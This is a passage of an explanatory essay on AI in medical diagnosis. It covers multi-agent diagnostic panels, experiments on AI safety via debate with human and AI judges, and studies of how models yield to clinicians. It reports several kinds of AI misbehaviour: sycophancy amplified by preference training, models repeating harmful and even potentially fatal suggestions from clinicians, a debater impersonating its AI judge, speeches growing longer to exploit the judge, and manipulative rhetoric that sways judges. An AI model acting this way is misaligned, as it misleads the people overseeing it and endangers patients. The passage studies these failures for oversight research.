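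Dr. Challenger does not deserve credit for all of this, since Dr. Hypothesis raised the possibility of a poison inside the hospital in the hand sanitiser case. The published comparison is between all five roles and none, so it does not isolate the value of an opponent. Keeping a written list of three candidate diagnoses could account for much of the gain.

The roles also reduced unnecessary testing. With GPT-5, the estimated cost per hard case fell from $8,409 to about $5,430, still more than the $4,725 that physicians with references spent. When the researchers gave the panel a tighter budget, the cost fell to $2,241, while accuracy fell only to 80.9%. An opponent could easily have driven costs up by demanding a test for every doubt, and Dr. Stewardship's veto presumably helped prevent that.

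Using several independent panels may help more than dividing one panel into roles. With o3, an older OpenAI model, the five roles raised accuracy from 78.6% to 81.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. When several panels worked on each case independently and another panel chose among their diagnoses, accuracy reached 85.5%. That was a statistically significant gain over o3 alone, so independent second opinions can evidently help even when they come from one model.

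### A debate about errors in medical notes

*BLUEmed* (You, Tran and colleagues, 2026) presents a debate system that checks notes doctors have already written. It looks for wrong medical terms that fit the sentence but change its meaning, such as "methotrexate" (a drug for cancer and arthritis) in place of "metformin" (a drug for diabetes). A spell-checker would miss this error because both words are spelled correctly.

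1. Two AI experts read the note. One can consult only material from the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, and the other only material from the health website WebMD.
2. Each says whether the note contains an error and, if so, names the wrong term and the right one.
3. If they disagree, each reads the other's argument and answers it.
4. An AI judge, which does not see the note, reads the arguments and checks each expert's claims against the other expert's source.
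5. A set of fixed rules filters out common false alarms. For example, if neither expert has named both a wrong term and its replacement, the note passes as correct.

The researchers tested this on 597 notes, and medical experts had planted an error in 311 of them. The figures below are for GPT-4o with a few worked examples in the prompt. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| System | Errors caught, out of 311 | Correct notes flagged, out of 286 | Accuracy |
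|---|---|---|---|
| One AI with WebMD | 93 | 27 | 59.0% |
| One AI with the Mayo Clinic | 87 | 31 | 57.3% |
| Two AIs and a judge, no sources | about 249 | about 200 | 55.9% |
| BLUEmed | about 199 | about 72 | 69.1% |

Without sources to consult, the debaters flagged about three quarters of all the notes. Their debate was barely more informative than flagging every note, which would have given an accuracy of 52.1%. BLUEmed caught fewer errors but raised far fewer false alarms. You and colleagues attribute this to the evidence that the experts retrieved. The fixed rules may also explain part of the difference, since most of them can only turn a warning into a pass. You and colleagues list a finer breakdown of the components as future work.

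BLUEmed still missed more than a third of the errors. Replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.2 did not help, and accuracy was 61.5%. Small open models performed at about the level of chance, because a debate between AIs that argue badly gives the judge no useful basis for a decision. At about $0.04 per note, the system is cheap enough to run on every note a hospital writes, but You and colleagues recommend using it to flag notes for a clinician to review, so an expert still does the last step even though no human takes part in the debate.

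### Facts that somebody has to gather

Microsoft's gatekeeper answers every question accurately and in clinical language. If the panel had asked it about the pulses of the man with the painful foot, it would have given the true finding. In reality the panel would have relied on the doctor, who had found them intact. The test measures how well an AI chooses its questions, which is an important part of diagnosis, but patients also forget things, misunderstand questions and leave out what embarrasses them.

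The test also contains no healthy patients. A panel that looked for a rare disease in everybody would not score worse on these cases, but in a clinic it would send many people for needless tests. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false positives. The emergency cases are more ordinary, but they also come from prepared records.

Studies of hospital records have the same gap. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes one in which an OpenAI model, given the profiles and histories of emergency patients, made a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), the researchers emphasise that the model had only text, while clinicians also have to attend to images, sounds and nonverbal cues. For example, a doctor can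 see that a patient is grey and sweating, but the notes may not mention it.

This objection weakens as models improve. Google's AMIE has already taken histories by text from 98 people before their clinic visits, with doctors supervising. Microsoft plans a larger test with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will receive their usual care and also talk to MAI-DxO, so that researchers can compare its recommendations with the doctors'. If it still outperforms doctors when the patients are real, the objection will be much weaker.

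Until machines can feel for a pulse, a person will have to do it, but that person could be a nurse, and needing them there doesn't justify letting them overrule the AI's diagnosis. A doctor who knows something the AI doesn't, such as that the patient rarely takes prescribed tablets, can tell the AI and let it reconsider. Doctors can't do this with knowledge they can't put into words or don't realise is relevant, so their unexplained unease might deserve some weight. It is hard to say how much, because a hunch and a prejudice can feel the same.

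### Blind spots that AIs share

Dr. Challenger is the same model as the colleagues it challenges. The role can prompt the model to look for contrary evidence, but it can't add information missing from the model. If the model is wrong about a disease, all five doctors are wrong about it. Members of an AI panel may also drop their own answers to agree with one another, losing even the differences they have. BLUEmed's separate sources are a partial remedy, as is using models from different companies. Yet in Shi and colleagues' study, the errors of two models from different companies overlapped more than the errors of a human and an AI.

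That seems to favour a human critic, but a critic also has to be right. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and somebody else gives a second opinion. If we treat Shi and colleagues' figures as correlations, we get the following results.

| Second opinion from | Accuracy | Overlap in errors | Share of the first AI's errors on which it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI from another company | 80% | 0.60 | 32% |
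| An expert as good as the AI | 80% | 0.41 | 47% |
| A much weaker expert | 47% | 0.41 | 6% |

An expert who is as accurate as the AI is the best critic of the three. An expert who trails the AI by as much as the physicians did on Microsoft's emergency cases is nearly useless, and the share of cases in which only the physician was right falls from 9.4% to about 1.2%. The overlap for doctors may differ, but the calculation shows that thinking differently from the AI can't make up for a large gap in accuracy.

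An AI's average accuracy can hide a category of cases in which it does worse than the expert. Triage was such a category for the six LLMs Srirag and colleagues tested, all of which anchored on the opening complaint. A panel of those LLMs would probably have agreed on many wrong triage grades, and that agreement would have looked like confirmation. Anyone who wants to remove the expert therefore needs evidence that the AI is better at the particular task, not just at diagnosis in general.

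Better models make fewer errors, so shared blind spots will do less damage overall. But copies of a model are likely to share the errors that remain, and debate among them will not expose those errors. An AI judge can also have weaknesses that debaters learn to exploit, as the solver in Kenton and colleagues' experiment did when it impersonated the judge. The panel's conclusions would still need occasional checks, either by people outside the panel or against patient outcomes, even if the panel outperformed every doctor.

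### Somebody has to answer for the decision

Suppose a panel of AIs had diagnosed neuropathy and the man had lost his leg. He could reasonably ask why it happened, who will compensate him and what will change. An AI might be able to explain why it happened, but it can't pay damages or lose a medical licence, and it has no standing to promise that the hospital will do better. Greater accuracy doesn't remove this problem, because a system that is right 99% of the time is still wrong about one patient in a hundred.

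However, the argument requires a responsible person or institution, not an expert's vote on every case. Hospital laboratories already take responsibility for automated blood analysers by calibrating them and testing them on samples with known values, without repeating each measurement by hand. A hospital or an AI company could similarly take responsibility for a diagnostic panel by auditing its results and paying for the harm it causes. This would be harder, because many diagnoses are never definitely confirmed and a mistaken one may go unnoticed for years.

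The usual alternative is for a doctor to sign off on each diagnosis. This makes the doctor responsible for the decision, but it catches errors only if the doctor can tell when the AI is wrong. By Reitich's formula, the more accurate the AI is, the better the doctor has to be at spotting its errors for the review to do more good than harm. A doctor who falls short can best serve the patient by approving everything, and then takes the blame for decisions the AI effectively made. So as AI improves, sign-off becomes worse at catching errors, even though somebody still needs to answer for them.

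Some decisions also have no correct answer that an AI could be better at finding. Two people with the same blocked artery may want different treatments, because one fears surgery and the other fears losing a leg. Microsoft hopes that future systems will take such wishes into account. A panel could explain the options and their risks better than most doctors, but the patient would still have to choose, and may well want to talk it over with a person.

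## Does hearing both sides bring people closer to the truth?

Leaving the expert out makes less sense if experts judge better after hearing AIs argue. Since 2022, researchers have tested whether hearing both sides helps people judge by giving them arguments for a true answer and a false one and asking them to choose. Nearly all of these judges were laypeople. The earliest experiments found no benefit, and later ones mostly found a moderate benefit. But one from October 2026 found that rhetoric can sway judges whether it supports the true answer or the false one.

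### Debates about a text the judge has not read

The early experiments used long texts with difficult multiple-choice questions. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked people who knew a text to write a convincing case for the correct answer and another for an incorrect one. Judges who had not read the whole text then saw both cases and chose an answer. The arguments did not help them. Neither side had replied to the other, so the same team's *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added a round of counter-arguments. Judges still did about as well without arguments as with them.

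Longer debates, in which the judge could ask questions, worked better. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which two debaters had read a science fiction story and the judge had not. Each debater defended one answer to a question about the story and could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. The judge decided when to stop and lost a few points for every extra round. The debaters were people, mostly from New York University's debate team, who stood in for capable future AIs and also took turns as judges.

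Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates. They did so in 74% of 96 consultancies, in which a single consultant argued for one answer, and that answer was wrong half the time. When GPT-4 argued instead of people, debate had no advantage, and judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. In debates, GPT-4 repeated its quotes and seldom engaged with its opponent's points. It was also bad at arguing for false answers. In consultancies, judges were right more often when it argued for the false answer (87%) than for the true one (74%).

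AI debaters soon improved. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues also staged debates about a text hidden from the judge, but used LLMs as the debaters. According to the survey *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), people were right 88% of the time after reading a debate, compared with 60% without one.

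Because the text is hidden from the judge, the debaters know more than the judge about questions whose answers the researchers already have. This gap is meant to resemble the one between a future AI and the person supervising it. The stories are fiction, so judges can't know the answer beforehand. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge began by giving each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being right.

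However, the judge is missing facts about the story, and each verified quote supplies one. Debate could therefore help mainly by providing evidence. This doesn't explain its advantage over consultancy in Michael and colleagues' experiment, because consultants quoted slightly more of the story per round than the two debaters did together. But it may explain much of the 28-point difference in Khan and colleagues' experiment, which compared people who saw a debate with people who saw none.

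The results are weaker when the judge has the same material as the debaters. Carro and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues in which AI judges had the same material, and debate did not consistently beat answering the question directly. A doctor judging a debate about their own patient has usually read the same notes as the AIs. The hidden-text results apply to that doctor only to the extent that the AIs can produce something the doctor hasn't seen, such as a recent guideline.

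### Judges who already have an opinion

Tests based on fiction also rule out prior opinions, which a doctor would certainly have. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, therefore chose COVID-19, a subject on which people disagree strongly. They selected 68 people from 650 candidates, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged whether claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. The 121 claims came from a collection that experts had checked against scientific articles.

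In each session, the judge first recorded an answer and a confidence rating. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o then argued over three rounds, one for "true" and one for "false". Both cited sources, and the judge could question either one. A consultancy had only one copy. The study included 448 sessions of each kind, and a session took about 11 minutes.

Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy under consultancy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. Judges with mainstream beliefs were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, because consultancy reduced their accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%. Sceptical judges improved under both, and the 4.7-point difference in favour of debate could be due to chance.

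Debate came out ahead in large part because judges in the consultancy sessions evidently found a single adviser persuasive whether or not it was right. Judges who started with the right answer gave it up in 71 of 140 sessions when the consultant argued for the wrong one. When the consultant argued for the right answer to judges who had started with the wrong one, they accepted the correction in 62 of 83 sessions.

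But these consultants argued for a false answer about half the time, and a good chatbot is wrong much less often. If people responded the same way to a more accurate consultant, one that was right 70% of the time would bring them to about 70% accuracy, the same as debate, and one that was right 90% of the time would bring them to about 79%. So the experiment shows that debate offers more protection when nobody knows whether the adviser can be trusted, which is the situation debate's inventors had in mind. It does not show that two debating AIs are better than one AI that gives its best answer.

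Debate also gave judges a more realistic idea of how sure to be. The Brier score averages the squared difference between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.335 after consultancy and 0.231 after debate, which is a clear improvement but only slightly better than always saying 50%.

### 507 people and ten technologies

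The largest of these studies is by Carro and colleagues, from October 2026. They wanted topics on which laypeople would have some opinion but little knowledge, so they chose ten scientific and technological developments, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers and images of black holes. For each topic they wrote ten pairs of specific statements, each with one true and one false. Their five experiments covered consultancy, debate on the statement itself, debate on a related statement, discussion among several people, and discussion between one person and two AIs.

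Claude Opus 4.5 played every debater and consultant. In a debate, two copies each made three speeches of up to 100 words. One debate was about American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned it, and the false one was that the government funded research and then decided such flight was not viable. The debater for the true statement pointed out that Concorde entered service in 1976. The opponent replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The rules required each side to stay consistent with a general position, and the opponent's was that nobody had managed to build a reliable supersonic aircraft. This requirement must have made some of the false statements hard to defend, at least when the judge knew of facts that contradicted the position, such as Concorde's entry into service.

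Among the 92 people who judged a debate on the statement, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The correction and corruption rates, calculated from the published figures, appear here alongside those from the COVID-19 study.

| | Right before | Right after | Correction rate | Corruption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
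| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | 45% | 15% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% | 46% | 31% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 35% (19 of 54) | 11% (4 of 38) |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 41% (16 of 39) | 44% (18 of 41) |

In both studies, consultancy corrected at least as large a share of errors as debate did. Debate still produced better results overall because far fewer people abandoned right answers. The opponent therefore helped mainly by defending judgements that were already correct, which is not how people usually describe the benefit of debate.

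The headline comparison is weaker than it looks because the debate group started ten points below the consultancy group. The gap arose partly because 51% of the debate group held the correct general belief about their topic, compared with 60% of the consultancy group. The debate group therefore had more errors to correct. If its low starting score was partly bad luck, its accuracy would also have risen somewhat on a second attempt without any debate.

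Carro and colleagues tested each group against its own starting point. With human judges, the only procedures they compared directly were the two kinds of debate, so they did not test whether debate beat consultancy. After the sessions, the debate group was 8.9 points more accurate than the consultancy group, but with groups this small the 95% interval runs from roughly −6 to +24 points. Chance and the unequal start are much less plausible explanations for the difference in corruption rates. If people had merely been guessing again, many more than 4 of the 38 right answers would have turned wrong.

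Even after the debate, judges were right 57.6% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Judges with the wrong general belief improved from 20.0% to 44.4%, so most still chose the false statement. In the experiment on related statements, people read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about another on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time. Carro and colleagues interpret this as a sign that what people had learned carried over, but the result was not significantly better than chance.

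Both procedures made people more confident. Under consultancy, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 even though accuracy fell slightly. After debate, confidence rose from 58 to 68, and more confident people were more likely to be right. Of everyone who had read a debate on the statement they were judging, 61.3% were right, compared with 74.0% of the roughly one quarter who were at least 75% confident. An overseer could accept only confident verdicts and send the rest for further checks, although about a quarter of the confident verdicts were still wrong.

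### Juries and votes

If one judge is right 58% of the time, several judges should do better. Suppose each of three judges is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, so

probability that the majority is right = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

This gives 61% with *p* = 0.576, 90% with *p* = 0.8, and 35% with *p* = 0.4. A majority vote strengthens whichever answer the individual judges already tend towards, so debate has to raise their individual accuracy above 50% before voting can help.

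Carro and colleagues tested this by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three after the fact; the members never met. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debates and in 62.5% afterwards, close to what the formula predicts. Weighting each vote by the judge's stated confidence raised the final figure to 65.3%, the highest in the study. That is a difference of two groups, so it is weak evidence for weighting. The gain from before the debate to after it was significant with both kinds of vote.

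In another experiment, discussing a debate in small groups made people more confident but not more accurate. They read the debate, gave an answer, and then talked for 3 to 10 minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Discussion with two AIs, one assigned to each statement, raised accuracy from 54.3% to 57.1%, but that could be chance. For a panel of doctors judging AI debates, voting before any discussion looks like the better option, and it takes less time.

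### When the judge is an AI

Most training debates would have AI judges, so it matters whether debate helps them too. Rahman and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy with every kind of AI judge they tried. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after debates, about as often as people were. When the researchers told it to judge as a person with a particular background and beliefs, and the debaters had information about that person, its accuracy rose to 78.5%.

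Carro and colleagues got mixed results. Without added beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debates, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop just short of statistical significance. The small open model Gemma 3 fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 also did no better with debate than with consultancy. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks, and these models already knew most of the facts. The results may differ from Rahman and colleagues' because the debaters in that study had reference material to cite.

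Some of the small models judged mostly by the order of the speeches. Llama 3.1 was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. A developer who used such a judge to train debaters, without swapping the order, would be rewarding them for little more than speaking first.

To imitate people with false beliefs, Carro and colleagues told AI judges to believe something false about the general topic. Debate moved Gemini 2.5 Pro towards the truth, from 3.5% to 20.2%, but moved GPT-5.2 further away, from 16.7% to 5.6%. People with mistaken beliefs were much easier to correct than these models. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a model that keeps a false belief after the debate may just be following its instructions.

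Conformity was a further problem on panels of AI judges, where judges gave way because they were outnumbered, whether or not they were right. Carro and colleagues put three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on a panel, gave some of them false beliefs, and had them discuss a debate. Judges in the minority changed their answers 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%.

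In the consensus panels, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during discussion. Carro and colleagues counted the 4% of panels that never agreed as wrong, which may account for much of that fall. Increasing the panels from three judges to seven made no reliable difference. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in seven-judge panels that mixed models from several companies, but lowered it slightly in panels of seven identical judges. The mixed judges also had different assigned personalities, so the gain may not come from the models alone.

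### Detective stories and rhetoric

In the experiments described so far, nobody deliberately gave either debater a stylistic advantage. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested what happens when only one side uses manipulative rhetoric. They used four short detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one AI accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, both choosing from the same pool of facts. The 369 judges had not read the stories. Each read one debate and said who they thought was guilty, with a small bonus for a correct answer.

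For each story, Liu and colleagues made a plain debate and versions in which one side used one of four devices: jargon, long-windedness, logical fallacies, or repeated appeals to the facts it had stated at the start. Sometimes the side accusing the culprit used the device and sometimes the side accusing the innocent suspect did, which let them separate the effect of the rhetoric from the effect of being right.

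Judges chose the side that spoke first 66.9% of the time when that side used a device, and 49.7% of the time when its opponent did. The study's main result is half of that difference, a shift of 8.6 percentage points towards the side using the device, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. Calculated from the published figures, judges' accuracy was about 60% when the device supported the truth and about 43% when it supported the false accusation.

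The 8.6-point result is for the four devices combined. Their separate effects ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for long-windedness, but none was statistically significant, and the study found no evidence that they differed from one another. The result comes from comparing debates in which one side used a device with debates in which the other side did, not with plain debates. In the plain debates, 70.8% of judges chose the side that spoke first, more than when that side used a device. This may be noise, since only 72 people judged plain debates, but it makes any comparison with plain debates less trustworthy than the comparison between the two sides.

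Liu and colleagues also screened the debates before showing them to people. They kept a manipulated version only if it moved at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. Otherwise, they generated a new one. Because this screening favored texts that worked, 8.6 points is probably more than the same devices would achieve in unselected debates. But the screening is a fairly realistic model of training, which also reinforces whatever sways an AI judge. The experiment shows that rhetoric selected for its effect on AI judges can affect people too.

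The study used only four stories, so the shift might be larger or smaller in other cases, and the published interval does not account for that. The small number of stories is an even bigger problem for another result. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order, but each story was presented in only one order. The two stories in which the truth came first were also the two on which people did best, so those stories may have been easier.

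Spotting the manipulation helped only a little. Of the 297 people who judged a manipulated debate, 88 could say afterwards which side had used more biased argument. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest, but they were no better at identifying the culprit. Nearly half of those who read a plain debate also reported bias, so a general warning to look out for rhetoric might just make people suspicious of everything. People who said they knew the device being used were swayed as much as others. Experience judging debates did not reliably help either, and highly confident judges were right less than half the time.

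Judges who wrote about physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. In a story about a stolen necklace, many judges focused on a colonel's large coat pockets, a good place to hide it. Others noticed that the debaters had mentioned marks left in the carpet by a guest's pointed heels. In that story, judges who relied on physical evidence were right in 29 of 34 cases, and the rest in 4 of 16. The association did not hold in the story about a missing quarterback, and nobody assigned judges to look for physical evidence.

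### Truth and rhetoric in the same debate

Carro and colleagues found that debate improved people's answers on average, and Liu and colleagues found that a debater could gain votes with rhetoric. Both findings can be true. When copies of one model debate each other with the same instructions, neither has much of an advantage in style, so being right can decide who wins. When one side argues more manipulatively, it gains some votes whether it is right or wrong.

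The two effects are of similar size. In Carro and colleagues' main debate experiment, 57.6% of people ended up with the true statement, 7.6 points above chance, and the devices in the detective debates made a difference of 8.6 points. These figures come from different tasks, so the difference between them means little, but they suggest that the advantage of telling the truth is small enough for a skilled liar to overcome. In the plain detective debates, the truth had no measurable advantage, with 37 of 72 people naming the real culprit. These were hard cases, because Liu and colleagues had paired each culprit with the innocent suspect whom earlier readers suspected most.

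The rhetoric matters most if developers use people's verdicts to train AIs. If a device gains a debater 8.6 points, training would reward using it in every debate, on either side. The debater's opponent would learn the same device, and the effects might then cancel out. Liu and colleagues never gave both sides a device, so nobody knows whether the correct side would regain its advantage or whether judges would find it harder to pick out the evidence from longer and more technical speeches. They also instructed the AIs to use these devices, so the study does not show how often debaters would discover them in training. The speeches of Kenton and colleagues' critic kept getting longer because its AI judge favoured length, which suggests that debaters would discover at least one of the devices quickly.

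The danger is smaller for a doctor who only wants help with a decision, because nobody is training the debaters on that doctor's verdicts. A hospital could also limit the length of speeches and swap their order, as several of these experiments did.

### If the judge were an expert

The simplest difference between an expert and these judges is that the expert would usually start out right. If debate corrected wrong answers and overturned right ones at the rates seen in the COVID-19 study, it would improve accuracy only for people who start below about 75%. At the rates in Carro and colleagues' main debate experiment, the limit is about 77%. A doctor who started out right 90% of the time would lose between 6 and 9 points at these rates. Experts' rates may be better, so the loss could be smaller or even turn into a gain. But a rise among people who start at 41% or 63% is not evidence that a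 good specialist would improve.

Rahman and colleagues' results for confident judges are the closest evidence here on people with firm opinions. Judges who began less than 40% sure corrected 61.5% of their errors after a debate, while those who began at least 70% sure corrected only 33.3%. The confident judges were no better at keeping their right answers, giving up 13.1% of them compared with 11.8% for the less confident judges. An expert's confidence is usually better founded, which should help protect right answers, but it could also make errors harder to correct.

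Skill at judging debates may matter in addition to knowledge of the subject. Most of Michael and colleagues' judges were trained debaters who learned the correct answer after every debate, and the better half of them were right at least 90% of the time. In a third of the debates that judges got wrong, they had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing their minds, which gave the other side no chance to reply. A rule requiring one more round would be easy to add. The detective study found no benefit from experience, but it relied on self-reported experience and gave each participant only one real case.

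An expert can also check the AIs' claims, which most of these judges could not do. Carro and colleagues told participants not to consult outside sources, and Liu and colleagues' judges never saw the stories. The doctor of the man with the painful foot could have stopped the debate, felt for the pulses again and asked about the other foot. If the doctor found no pulse, it would hardly matter which AI had argued better.

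## Does the AI yield only when the expert is right?

An AI that suspects a blocked artery should keep saying so if the doctor merely insists that the problem is neuropathy, but should change its mind if a scan shows that the arteries are open. If it gives way in both cases, it is no check on the doctor, and if it never gives way, it can't use what the doctor knows. Tests on medical cases have found models with each fault, and attempts to fix one have often produced the other.

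### Why training favours agreement

Developers train chatbots partly on human approval, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second AI, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot is then trained to give answers that score highly with the reward model. People tend to like answers that agree with them. As *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) explains, the reward model therefore learns to treat agreement as a feature of a good answer. Sharma and colleagues analysed about 15,000 such comparisons and estimated that matching the user's beliefs made people about 6% more likely to choose an answer.

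Training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. In the standard mathematical treatment,

new odds = old odds × e^(*d*/*β*),

where the odds are those of giving one answer instead of another, *d* is the difference between their reward scores, and *β* measures how firmly the training holds the chatbot to its earlier behaviour. Say that a chatbot is equally likely to agree or disagree with a user, and that people prefer the agreeing answer 53% of the time. That preference corresponds to a score difference of ln(53/47), or 0.12. If *β* is 0.05, the odds of agreeing go from 1 to 1 to about 11 to 1, and the chatbot now agrees 92% of the time. These figures are invented, but *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the same path from people's comparisons to a biased reward and then to amplified agreement. It also notes that most earlier evidence for this explanation is observational.

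In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The company began withdrawing it three days later, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* (2025) quotes the company as saying that the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

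Models trained on human preferences differ widely in how easily they yield, so developers evidently have some control over this. *Via Negativa* therefore seems too pessimistic when it argues that no amount of preference data can stop models from yielding too easily. It traces the problem to asking people which answer they prefer.

### Sixty-one cases with good and bad advice

The most detailed study of how clinicians' opinions affect an AI used 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested eight models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They ran them in 21 configurations, which differed mainly in how much the model reasoned before answering. Each configuration worked through every case 20 times under each of three conditions:

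1. The model saw only the case.
2. It also saw an expert's input, taken from the journal's discussion of the case. This consisted of a list of possible diagnoses, including the correct one, and sensible next steps.
3. It saw misleading input instead. The correct diagnosis was missing from the list, and the next steps were ones that an inexperienced doctor might suggest.

The models were instructed to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician, but they still borrowed from the clinician. After expert input, the share of runs in which a model recommended at least three of the clinician's next steps rose from 20.3% to 53.8%.

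Expert input raised the share of runs that listed the correct diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average, and misleading input lowered it by 5.4. All 21 configurations gained significantly from expert input, and 14 lost significantly from misleading input. The effects varied widely between models.

| Runs that listed the correct diagnosis | Model alone | After expert input | After misleading input |
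|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 91.7% | 26.8% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 75.5% | 95.8% | 65.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | 78.9% | 88.1% | 79.1% |

Some of the gain may come from the model copying the correct diagnosis from the expert's list. Lopez and colleagues could not distinguish this from better reasoning.

The last column matters most for catching errors, because the AI helps most when it supplies a correct diagnosis that the doctor has missed. GPT-4o supplied the correct diagnosis in 56.6% of runs when working alone, but in only 26.8% after reading a doctor's list that left it out. It therefore lost more than half its value as a check, even though the list gave no argument against the correct diagnosis.

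A smaller test used lists that real clinicians had written for an earlier trial of AI as a first or second opinion. Clinicians had missed the diagnosis in five of that trial's cases. In three of these, their lists made no difference to GPT-4o, but in another, the share of runs in which it named the right diagnosis fell from 90.0% to 2.2%. So a modest average loss can include a few cases in which the AI rarely catches the clinicians' error.

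### Harmful recommendations

The misleading input also contained 246 harmful next steps that could, for example, delay a necessary treatment or expose the patient to a needless procedure. Clinicians graded how much harm each could do. The table shows the average share of these steps that models then included in their own recommendations. The numbers of steps were calculated from the published percentages.

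| Potential harm | Number of steps | Repeated in at least one of 20 runs | Repeated in more than half of the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 59 | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 99 | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 61 | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 27 | 32.1% | 5.3% |

A single lapse in 20 runs counts in the third column, so those figures overstate the risk in any one conversation. On average, the models were more careful with more dangerous suggestions. But GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal steps at least once, compared with 11.1% for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting.

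Lopez and colleagues distinguish this copying from ordinary sycophancy. A doctor can see that a chatbot is agreeing when it says "you're right", but a copied suggestion looks like part of the AI's own analysis.

### Giving way and holding firm

Lopez and colleagues then had simulated clinicians argue with the models. Each model named the most likely diagnosis from its list. If it wrongly chose aplastic anaemia, for instance, the clinician argued for the correct answer, pernicious anaemia. If it had chosen correctly, the clinician argued for a plausible but wrong alternative. The study measured two things:

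- Corrigibility is the share of initially wrong diagnoses that the model changed to the right one after a correct argument.
- Resilience is the share of initially right diagnoses that the model kept after a wrong argument.

In Reitich's terms, corrigibility is the correction rate and resilience is 100% minus the corruption rate, both measured here on the AI's answers instead of the doctor's. A good opponent would score highly on both, but models that did well on one often did badly on the other. With more reasoning, GPT-5's resilience rose from 54.3% to 93.8%, while its corrigibility fell from 86.4% to 26.3%. GPT-4o yielded to every correct argument and to 97.0% of the wrong ones.

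These rates determine how much a doctor can learn from the AI's reaction. The last two columns below show this, calculated with Bayes' rule, for a doctor who is right in half of all disputes with the AI.

| | Corrigibility | Resilience | Chance the doctor is right if the AI gives way | Chance the doctor is right if the AI holds firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 3.0% | 51% | about 0% |
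| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86.4% | 54.3% | 65% | 20% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26.3% | 93.8% | 81% | 44% |
| Qwen3-80B with reasoning | 11.9% | 93.4% | 64% | 49% |

The doctor learns almost nothing when GPT-4o concedes. It would be very informative if GPT-4o kept its answer, but it hardly ever does. GPT-5 without reasoning is most useful when it keeps its answer, because it does so much more often when it is right. With reasoning, GPT-5 keeps its answer so often that the doctor learns little when it does, while a concession is fairly strong evidence that the doctor is right.

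Reasoning made GPT-5 less likely to yield, but apparently not better at telling good arguments from bad ones. Without reasoning, it yielded to correct arguments 41 percentage points more often than to wrong ones, and with reasoning the gap was only 20 points. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the mistakes a model still makes after reasoning at length may be the hardest to correct. Even so, the right diagnosis was already on the model's own list in every dispute.

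At these rates, GPT-5 without reasoning would end up with the right diagnosis more often than GPT-5 with reasoning if the doctor were right in more than about 40% of disputes. Below that, GPT-5 with reasoning would do better. A hospital might therefore want its trainees to use an AI that yields less readily than the one its specialists use.

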